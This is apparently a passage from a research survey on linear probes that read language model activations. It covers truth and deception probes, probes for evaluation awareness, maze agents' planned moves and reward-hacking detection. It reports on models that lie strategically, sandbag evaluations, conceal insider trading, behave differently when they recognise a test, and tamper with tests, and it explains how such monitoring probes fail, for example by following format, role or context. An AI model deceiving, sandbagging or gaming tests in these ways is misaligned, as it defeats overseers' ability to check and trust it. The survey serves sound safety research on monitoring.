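In another experiment, a method called LEACE removed everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes retrained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on the kind they were trained on, but transferred to only some of the others. Which transfers still worked depended on which kind had been removed, as one would expect if each pair of kinds shared somewhat different directions.

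The general direction had little useful effect on the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it compared the correct answer to a factual question with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the difference in log probability between the two answers. Directions specific to one domain increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

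The relationship between kinds of truth also changes during training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers then train it further to act as a chat assistant. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on factual, definitional, logical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy. In the chat versions they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues think this change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though the two changes occurring together doesn't show that one caused the other. Whatever the cause, developers who test a truth probe on one version of a model can't assume it will work as well after further training.

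### From false statements to strategic deception

Safety researchers care most about deception that serves some purpose, such as hiding a broken rule. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors trained a probe to detect this kind of deception. They gave the model the same factual statements as replies under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be dishonest. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the method leaves out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the statement true or false. It therefore has to learn the difference between the instructions, which makes it a probe for intended dishonesty more than for truth.

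Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors tested the probe on more realistic cases, including a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Its AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, an impressive result for a probe trained on short factual statements. But a monitor also needs a threshold. With the threshold set to give 1% false positives, they originally reported that the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies, but the corrected figure is 73.2%. The probe also raised false alarms on honest replies, and follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

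Two later studies on smaller models got weaker results. Natarajan and colleagues used the same default instructions on Gemma 2 9B and got an AUROC of 0.518 on sandbagging. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive role-play with Llama-3.1-8B and got AUROCs of 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.706 on false reports about insider trading. They then split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and searched for a few that would make the probe transfer better. With about 14 or 15 components, AUROC rose by 0.23 on sandbagging and 0.22 on insider trading. The information was in the activations, but ordinary training had found the wrong direction. But the search used labelled examples from the target datasets. When a language model instead picked components whose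 descriptions sounded general, AUROC rose to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

*Liars' Bench* (Kieron Kretschmar and co-authors, 2025) is a harder test, with 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models and spread over seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the threshold is set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions have a balanced accuracy near chance on most of these datasets. In the hardest dataset, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and it counts as lying if it denies knowledge it has shown elsewhere. On this dataset, the benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUROC of 0.12, so it mostly ranked lies as more honest than honest replies.

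The probe read layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues trained another with the same recipe at layer 40. Its AUROC was 0.936, but at the 1% threshold it still caught none of the 139 lies. Even that AUROC may come largely from wording. Nearly all the lies are denials and most of the honest replies are not, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Among replies with the identical wording "I do not know the answer", the probe's AUROC was 0.779, a little better than nearly all random directions, most of which scored below 0.733.

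Natarajan and colleagues asked whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets:

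| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic because it is the highest of 16 probes' scores on the test data itself. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing a probe on half of each dataset and ranking all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. They also wrote new test scenarios for each type of deception, and the matching probe beat the default one on 12 of 16. Matching a probe to the expected type of deception helps, but requires knowing the type in advance.

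They also trained probes directly on each dataset, and nine of the ten reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. So although the general probes failed, lies could be distinguished from honest replies in almost every dataset once researchers had labels for it. Such high scores might partly reflect quirks of the datasets. The results favour building a new probe for each kind of deception over reusing an old one.

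### How context can reverse a probe

An example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests why a probe might do worse than chance. They told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When an executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes, the default probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive. The probe may have been detecting whether a reply departed from what the role called for.

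Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small game that can separate these possibilities. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give a rival the opposite value.

| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model behaves honestly. There, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe will read. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that reads the prescribed answer will get every case backwards. A researcher who thinks it reads truth may then conclude that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

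Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit with rivals. The prescribed answer to rivals was the opposite bit, so the same scores give an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for that answer. A new probe trained on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 for the true bit, so the truth was still decodable even though the first probe seemed to show otherwise. In many of the trained models, probes trained only on allies read the true bit correctly with rivals at earlier layers but gave the opposite bit at later ones. This makes sense, since the final layers prepare the model's answer.

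Training on both groups is only a partial remedy, because it requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying. It also used about twice as much data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. And since the prompt states the bit, the second probe may just be reading a copy of the prompt. To check this, Jayabahu had the model infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 deeper in the network, which is evidence against simple copying. But attempts to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed.

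The reversal depends on the model's behaviour as well as on the labels. It did not appear in two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, regardless of the bit. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals. Small changes in how researchers fit a probe also matter. On one version of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on that version and a probe fitted on another were both perfectly accurate with allies, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on the same conversations with rivals. High accuracy on honest behaviour is therefore very weak evidence of how either probe will perform when the model lies.

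A similar reversal can happen during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on yes-or-no questions with known answers and applied it to Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. On new questions, the probe then scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed.

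Lampinen and colleagues next added opposite-day examples to the training data, a remedy similar to training on allies and rivals together. The new probe worked with or without the opposite-day instruction. They then tested it on a long conversation about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model came to describe itself as a god. The probe stayed reliable on basic science questions throughout both conversations, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, despite the opposite-day training.

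The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras, the subject of the second conversation, fell from 77.8% to zero. Two other experiments suggest that the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. When the script had the model argue both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the probe's scores rose and fell as the speaker changed. When the context was a science-fiction story, they changed much less. The probe seems to have followed what the current character would treat as true. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a handful of conversations, and some of their questions, such as whether a model has subjective experiences, have no settled answer. The questions about chakras are less disputable and showed the same pattern.

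This failure is awkward for a monitor because developers would particularly want to catch a model that has slipped into a false role, and the probe may rate that model's claims as true. As with negation, researchers can separate the properties the probe confuses only in situations they have thought to include.

### Do probes based on personas transfer better?

If a model's behaviour depends on the character it is playing, a probe might transfer better by reading the character directly. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three principal components along which the characters differed most. They then trained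 probes only on each reply's position along these components. With only three inputs, a probe has less chance to learn the quirks of its training set.

These probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they came from. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Mahadik and Skapars also got useful results from a direction built by subtracting the average honest character from the average deceptive one, without training a probe on any labelled lies.

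Results at larger scale are mixed. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the method for Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on *Liars' Bench* and one other dataset. The probe using three components had an average transfer AUROC of 0.639, below the 0.732 of ordinary probes trained on one dataset. The direction defined by the difference between deceptive and honest characters scored 0.832. Adding ten characters who either deny or are honest about what they know raised this to 0.916. This extended direction also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but on Qwen it scored 0.453, compared with 0.559 for ordinary probes.

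Two comparisons make the persona directions' advantage look less specific to deception. With the difficult dataset about denied knowledge excluded, an ordinary probe trained on several kinds of lie at once scored 0.915 on Llama, about the same as the extended persona direction's 0.917. A direction built from sycophantic and blunt characters, none of whom were deceptive, scored 0.936. Persona directions may partly detect a manner of speaking that often goes with lying. When Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest denials with identical wording, the main persona directions did no better on Llama than the best random ones. Personas seem a reasonable way to get a broader probe without labelled lies, but they haven't yet solved the problem of transfer.

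### Could any probe capture truth completely?

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that a perfect truth probe is impossible in principle. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. One example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe classes the sentence as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe classes it as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way.

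The argument works for any fixed probe that must label every sentence true or false, as long as the language can describe the probe. It applies equally to linear probes and complicated nonlinear classifiers, so despite the title, it gives no special reason to doubt that truth has a direction. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps with some paradoxical sentences, since "This sentence is not true" can consistently receive 0.5. But "This sentence's score is below 0.5" creates a new problem.

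Jansma tested the idea on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 new sentences, but its scores on sentences about its own output were erratic. It scored "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone doesn't explain the erratic scores.

In practice the argument matters little, because it guarantees errors only on unusual sentences about the probe itself, which a monitor could screen out or ignore. A probe could be wrong about every such sentence and still be an excellent lie detector. A model also couldn't use these sentences to disrupt the monitoring of its other statements, because one strange sentence doesn't change a probe's scores on the rest. The failures on sycophancy, denied knowledge and role-play are much more serious, because they involve ordinary replies that a deployed model might well produce.

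## Can probes read what a model takes its situation to be?

Truth probes failed on several kinds of lie, but probes trained directly on labelled examples of those lies usually worked, which is encouraging for the argument by analogy. Researchers have also trained probes for many states that concern a model's surroundings, such as where a place is, who the user is, and whether a conversation is a test. They can often label the actual situation by choosing the prompt, but it is harder to label what the model takes the situation to be, which can differ.

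### Places, dates and users

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations to predict dates and the coordinates of named places. These probes output numbers instead of classes, so the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

A place's spelling partly indicates its location, since a name ending in "-ville" or "-grad" narrows down the region. *How High Is 0.6?* measured how much by predicting coordinates from short letter sequences, without activations. This reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes closed 63 to 77% of the gap between those scores and a perfect score of 1. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.88 on world places would close (0.88 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 69% of the gap. Within New York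 City, the letter sequences reached 0.33, while the published probes scored 0.22 with the 7B model and 0.36 with the 70B model. So there is good evidence that Llama-2 represents where places are in the world, but not where they are within New York City.

A user's traits are closer to the model's own situation than the location of a city is, because the model has to infer them from the conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used 2,400 to 4,500 synthetic conversations per trait and divided each trait into categories, such as child, adolescent, adult and older adult for age. The probes were 94 to 98% accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* reached 92 to 98% with a text classifier that used only the wording of the conversations.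 The classifier's accuracy fell to between 76 and 90% when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat.

This doesn't show that the model ignores its user's age. A model can infer a user's traits only from the text, so anything it infers must in principle be predictable from the text. But the role-played users make their traits obvious, so a probe that detects mentions of homework and a bedtime will give the same answer as one that detects the model's conclusion about the user. To tell the two kinds of probe apart, researchers would need conversations with subtle or misleading cues.

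### A comparison across 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders would help with probing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a New York landmark is in Manhattan, whether a tweet is happy, or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained probes on the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,024 examples.

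On average, logistic regression on the original activations beat the probes that used these features. It also did better when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, and when some of the labels were wrong. In the standard setting, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task by its validation score. They chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and for the other 99 they chose one of five conventional methods, which included logistic regression and some nonlinear classifiers.

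That 88% counts a linear probe's wins over a rival, not the tasks it handles well. A method can win by scoring 0.60 when its rival scores 0.55. Any share of successes would also depend on the mix of tasks, and Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately included some that they expected to be hard. Their comparison still makes plain logistic regression a sensible first choice for probing a new state. But most of their tasks concern properties of a text or facts about the world, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model represents its own circumstances.

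### Probing for evaluation awareness

Developers test models before releasing them, and the results are useful only if a model behaves the same way in ordinary use. A model could behave differently if it represents that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually look for this by having another model search the reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". But a model may stop making such remarks and still recognise tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking is also an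 imperfect method, because the question itself raises the subject of testing.

A probe could avoid both problems. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained six probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One training set had 203 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They filled in the model's answer both ways and took the difference between the mean activations at the answer letter for "yes" and for "no". "Yes" was option A about half the time. The other training sets included 280 questions about whether a prompt came from testing or deployment, 538 comparisons between textbook reasoning problems and real user requests, and 612 questions about whether a simple factual statement was true.

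The evaluation used prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as coming from testing or deployment. Each probe's score for a prompt was its average score over all of the prompt's tokens.

| What the classifier was built from | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect answers about whether a prompt came from testing | 24 | 0.829 |
| "Yes" and "no" to being tested | 23 | 0.816 |
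| Correct and incorrect answers about simple facts | 23 | 0.795 |
| Textbook problems and real requests | 24 | 0.794 |
| Weakest of the six probes | 71 | 0.642 |
| Number of special characters in the prompt | none | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | none | 0.584 |

These scores are somewhat too high, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the best of 80 layers. The yes-or-no probe generalised most consistently to other sources, including mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and real requests to ChatGPT.

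The third row is surprising because a probe built from simple facts did almost as well as one built from questions about being tested. The top probe also came from a contrast between correct and incorrect answers. It seems more likely that several of these directions pick up some broad property, such as how much a text resembles an exam, than that truth probes transfer to evaluation awareness. Many of the scored prompts are requests, such as one for a lecture on project planning, and a request is neither true nor false.

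Nguyen and colleagues then ran the yes-or-no probe on existing tests of deception. It classified 100% of the prompts about concealed insider trading as tests, along with 94.2% of those about deliberate underperformance and 80.6% of those that set up a role-play. It flagged only 37.0% of a set of short scenarios in which lying is advantageous. If the probe reads evaluation awareness, many deception tests are too artificial to show how a model behaves in ordinary use. That interpretation calls for caution, because the probe mistakenly flagged real users' requests that looked like benchmark questions, such as one to find the non-repeating elements in a list of numbers. The prompts it classed as tests also often had more structure and formatting.

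Steering with the probes' directions had little effect. A prompt stating that the model was being tested on hazardous knowledge and should answer badly to avoid being shut down lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence telling the model it was now deployed recovered 83%. The model's answers therefore depended on what it was told about its situation, but apparently not through these directions.

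### Does the signal grow with model size?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the yes-or-no method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor multiplies the signal by another fixed factor. Such a law would let developers forecast the signal's strength in a model they haven't built yet.

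The evidence for the trend is thin. Three of the four model families in the main analysis included only one or two sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because of their unusual results and concerns that their training had included benchmark data. They also measured the signal as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, so a probe that ranked prompts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, counted as much as one with an AUROC of 0.7. Larger models also have more layers, so their best-layer score has more chances to be high by luck.

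*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the test on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether the same prompts came from testing or deployment, a question that guessing would get right half the time.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Best probe's AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
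|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 56%, 49%, 48%, 59%, 62%, 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 77%, 61%, 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 51%, 52% |

The results don't fit a simple power law. As models get larger, the signal rises and then falls in Qwen, and only falls in Gemma. The smallest Llama model has the highest AUROC, even though it was close to guessing when asked and gave a usable answer only 60% of the time. Two checks showed no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, so contamination is a weak reason for leaving Qwen out.

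The best layer also moved, from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to much earlier in the largest ones. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models may represent the context more abstractly and in earlier layers. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, there is a simpler explanation. Its best probe was at the first of 48 layers (0.021 of the way through the network), and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step. No information has moved between tokens at that point, so each activation depends only on its own token. The probe's direction can therefore reflect only the difference between the answer letters, and a prompt's score depends only on which tokens it contains. This probe still reached an AUROC of 0.75, so a score that high on this benchmark doesn't require any representation of being tested.

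### Is the probe reading the format?

Benchmark questions tend to look alike, and real requests rarely look like them. Suppose 90% of test prompts and 10% of deployment prompts are multiple-choice. A probe that detects only the multiple-choice format will classify 90% of each group correctly. If researchers balance the format so that half of each group is multiple-choice, the same probe's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

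Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran an experiment of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, crossing format (structured or casual) with context (test or deployment). The structured test prompts came from standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, and the casual deployment prompts were real users' opening messages to a chatbot. The casual test prompts were the first lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark. The structured deployment prompts were the users' messages, rewritten as benchmark questions by another language model. One probe was trained on only the two usual groups, benchmark questions and casual user messages, and a second was trained on all four. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

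| Prompts | Origin | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the four groups, the first probe is 51% accurate, almost exactly what a probe that read only format would get. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups used to train the probe. A formal style can't explain it either, because when the other model rewrote users' messages in an academic tone without changing their layout, the probe flagged almost none of them. Results were nearly the same at every layer reported.

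The experiment shows that the usual probe follows layout. Whether that is an error depends on what the probe is meant to read. The labels record where each prompt came from, which the model can't see. A question with four lettered options is good evidence of a test, even if it began as a real user's request, and the first line of an ordinary-sounding conversation is no evidence of one. The model could also be relying on format, in which case a perfect probe for what it takes its situation to be might make the same "mistakes" as the usual probe.

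The second probe's success is also ambiguous. Devbunova trained and tested it on the same four collections, so it may have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the other model's rewriting style. Neither probe flagged any of 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks as tests, although all of them are. Devbunova claims only that the standard way of training probes fails to isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

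### Recognition without words

One reply to the format objection is to train a probe on one type of task and test it on another. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, did this with two model organisms that use Python type hints more often in test-like contexts. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data the code expects, and in these models their use is a visible sign of how the model is treating a task. The researchers also resampled parts of the models' reasoning until they could detect no remarks about being tested. The gap in type hints between test and deployment contexts was still 7.0% in the main organism, a Nemotron model, and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Evidently, the models' recognition of the context could affect their code without appearing in their reasoning.

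The probes were trained only on non-coding tasks, but they still separated test from deployment contexts on coding tasks. On the models' responses, their AUROC was 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. The layout of a multiple-choice benchmark can't easily explain this, since these tasks involved writing code. The result is the best evidence that part of the signal is more general than format, though both scores are moderate.

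The models also had special training that made the distinction between testing and deployment matter. *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* describes a Nemotron model organism that learned to treat any contact with a fictional company called Wood Labs as a test. Such training may create a cleaner signal than an ordinary model has. A probe could also fail to separate recognising a test from preparing the trained response to one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separates these with "context probes" for the situation and "behavior probes" for the choice of action. Steering a model organism with a context probe made it behave more as it did in tests, without a proportional increase in its remarks about them. This suggests that the context direction influences behaviour rather than just resulting from it.

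### Using the model's own recognition as the label

In most of these experiments, researchers score the probe against the origin or framing of the prompt. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also compared it with the model's own remarks. They built directions from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and tested six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, every model's probe separated benchmark prompts from real requests with an AUROC above 0.7. But across individual prompts, the probe's score correlated only weakly with whether the model said it was being tested. The correlation was at most 0.19, and in four of the six models the highest value was below what random directions gave. The models rarely made such remarks, which made a correlation harder to detect,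 and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to provide the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol seems to mean roughly what they intended. The model added it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, but on only 0.1% when the system prompt included a statement that it was not being evaluated. The layout was the same in both cases, so the model isn't responding to layout alone. Without that statement, however, it depends heavily on exam-like cues, and it added the symbol on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. This supports the idea that a probe that tracks format may partly be tracking the cues the model itself uses to recognise a test.

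They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes built on the original Qwen model. The directions built from contrasting prompts, including the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets. The best probe, trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned being tested, had a median of 0.661:

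| Dataset | Direction from 16 prompt pairs | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests to ChatGPT | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH, a reasoning benchmark | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench, a test of evaluation awareness | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers, prompts that invite evaluation awareness | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The high scores on BBH mean little because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Two methods that translate activations into words were also unreliable.

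The direction from the 16 pairs did affect the model's behaviour, even though it is nearly useless for predicting which prompts the model will treat as tests. Steering towards evaluation raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse, with probes that could separate the prompts but barely changed behaviour.

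Probes can detect that a prompt looks like a test, and some of what they detect carries over to new types of task. But developers can't yet rely on them to determine whether a particular model has recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately kept the probes from learning what the symbol meant, and the extra training they gave the model may have changed its activations in ways that hurt probes built on the original model. A probe trained on the symbol might do much better, but an ordinary model doesn't mark the prompts it recognises as tests, so developers would have no such labels for the models they want to monitor.

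## Can probes read a model's next move or its emotions?

Labels are easier to find when a state leads to something people can observe. Researchers can record which way an agent moves, or whether it deletes a test it has failed, and then train a probe on activations from shortly before the action. Emotions have no such event to record, so the main study of them took its labels from stories.

### Predicting the next move

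In their maze experiments, Dimofte and colleagues wanted to know which move a model favoured at each point in its reasoning, before it announced one. They cut the reasoning off at a given token, made the model answer immediately, and used that answer (up, down, left or right) as the label for the activation at that token.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B. Qwen's reasoning had a median length of about 18,000 tokens, so choosing which tokens to read was a large part of the problem. Dimofte and colleagues chose them with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to write. They kept the 20 tokens in each chain of reasoning (60 for Qwen) where the lens gave the most probability to direction words such as "left". This step used no labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.25. The nonlinear probe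 is a neural network with one hidden layer.

| Training tokens | Test tokens | GPT-OSS, linear | GPT-OSS, nonlinear | Qwen, linear | Qwen, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the lens | Chosen by the lens | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.503 | 0.621 |
| Random | Chosen by the lens | 0.751 | 0.818 | 0.432 | 0.528 |
| Random | Random | 0.655 | 0.721 | 0.347 | 0.396 |

More than half of the improvement from the bottom row to the top came from testing the same probe on better tokens. The choice of layer mattered much less. On the chosen tokens, linear probes for GPT-OSS-20B scored between 0.795 and 0.818 at every layer from 11 to 20. Qwen's scores may be lower partly because its probes were trained on only 556 chains, compared with 2,880 for GPT-OSS-20B.

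The main doubt is that a probe may only be reading the word the model has just written, because the tokens the lens ranks highest are the words UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT. Dimofte and colleagues checked this by dropping every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it. Accuracy still rose with the lens's score, so the probes detect more than the words, but the scores in the table include these easier tokens. They also trained probes to tell whether the goal lay to the agent's left or right, a label that comes from the maze and doesn't depend on the model's answer. On GPT-OSS-20B the linear probe scored 0.884, where guessing gives 0.5. But an agent whose goal is on the left will usually go left, so this result doesn't show whether the probe is detecting the goal's location or the planned move.

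A forced answer shows what the model would do if interrupted, which may not be what it finally does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used the agent's actual moves as labels. They recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before and just after it reasoned about a maze, then trained a small transformer on these activations to predict the agent's next ten moves. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from the earlier activations and 66.5% from the later ones. The earlier activations were better for predicting runs of five moves, with 7.3% of runs entirely correct. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because agents often keep going in the same direction. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to predict but the longer route harder.

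Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the agent's mistakes came from failing to pursue the goal or from a poor representation of the maze. They trained probes to take an activation and the coordinates of a square, and predict whether the square held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. On 11-by-11 mazes, a nonlinear probe was 75.7% accurate and a linear one 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model represents the maze nonlinearly, but the design puts linear probes at a disadvantage. A linear probe adds separate contributions from the activation and the coordinates, so the activation can't change which square scores highest for "goal". Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their version of this test.

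Arghal and colleagues used the nonlinear probe to decode a map at each step. On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been best on the decoded map. This fits an agent that pursues its goal using an imprecise map. But some of the agreement must be chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good. Overall, the agent's moves also matched the real maze slightly better than the decoded one.

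These probes also don't show that the model uses the information they read to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations at a single layer, at the kind of tokens their probes had read, the agent's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer.

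The prompt assigns the "goal" in these mazes, but one behavioural test showed something closer to a goal acquired in training. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training on text about games had taught the model to associate keys with progress. The probing experiments used mazes without keys, so it is unknown whether a probe could detect this tendency.

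### Detecting reward hacking

A coding agent can pass its tests by fixing the code or by tampering with the tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies such cheating in open models. Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, found the signal, a direction in the models' activations, by difference of means on simple synthetic examples of code. To see what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet text that scored highest on it. One passage describes computers that manufacturers had tuned to look fast in speed tests. Another describes a system that converted aerial photographs to street maps and hid information in the maps so that it could recover the photographs later.

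These passages have little in common with the training examples except that something satisfies a measure without doing the intended job. That is good evidence that the direction represents a general concept. It also means that a model could get a high score from reading about cheating while doing nothing wrong itself.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and detect reward hacking that a language model misses when monitoring the written reasoning. It also found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. Because the labels are this broad, a probe could do well partly by detecting evaluation awareness.

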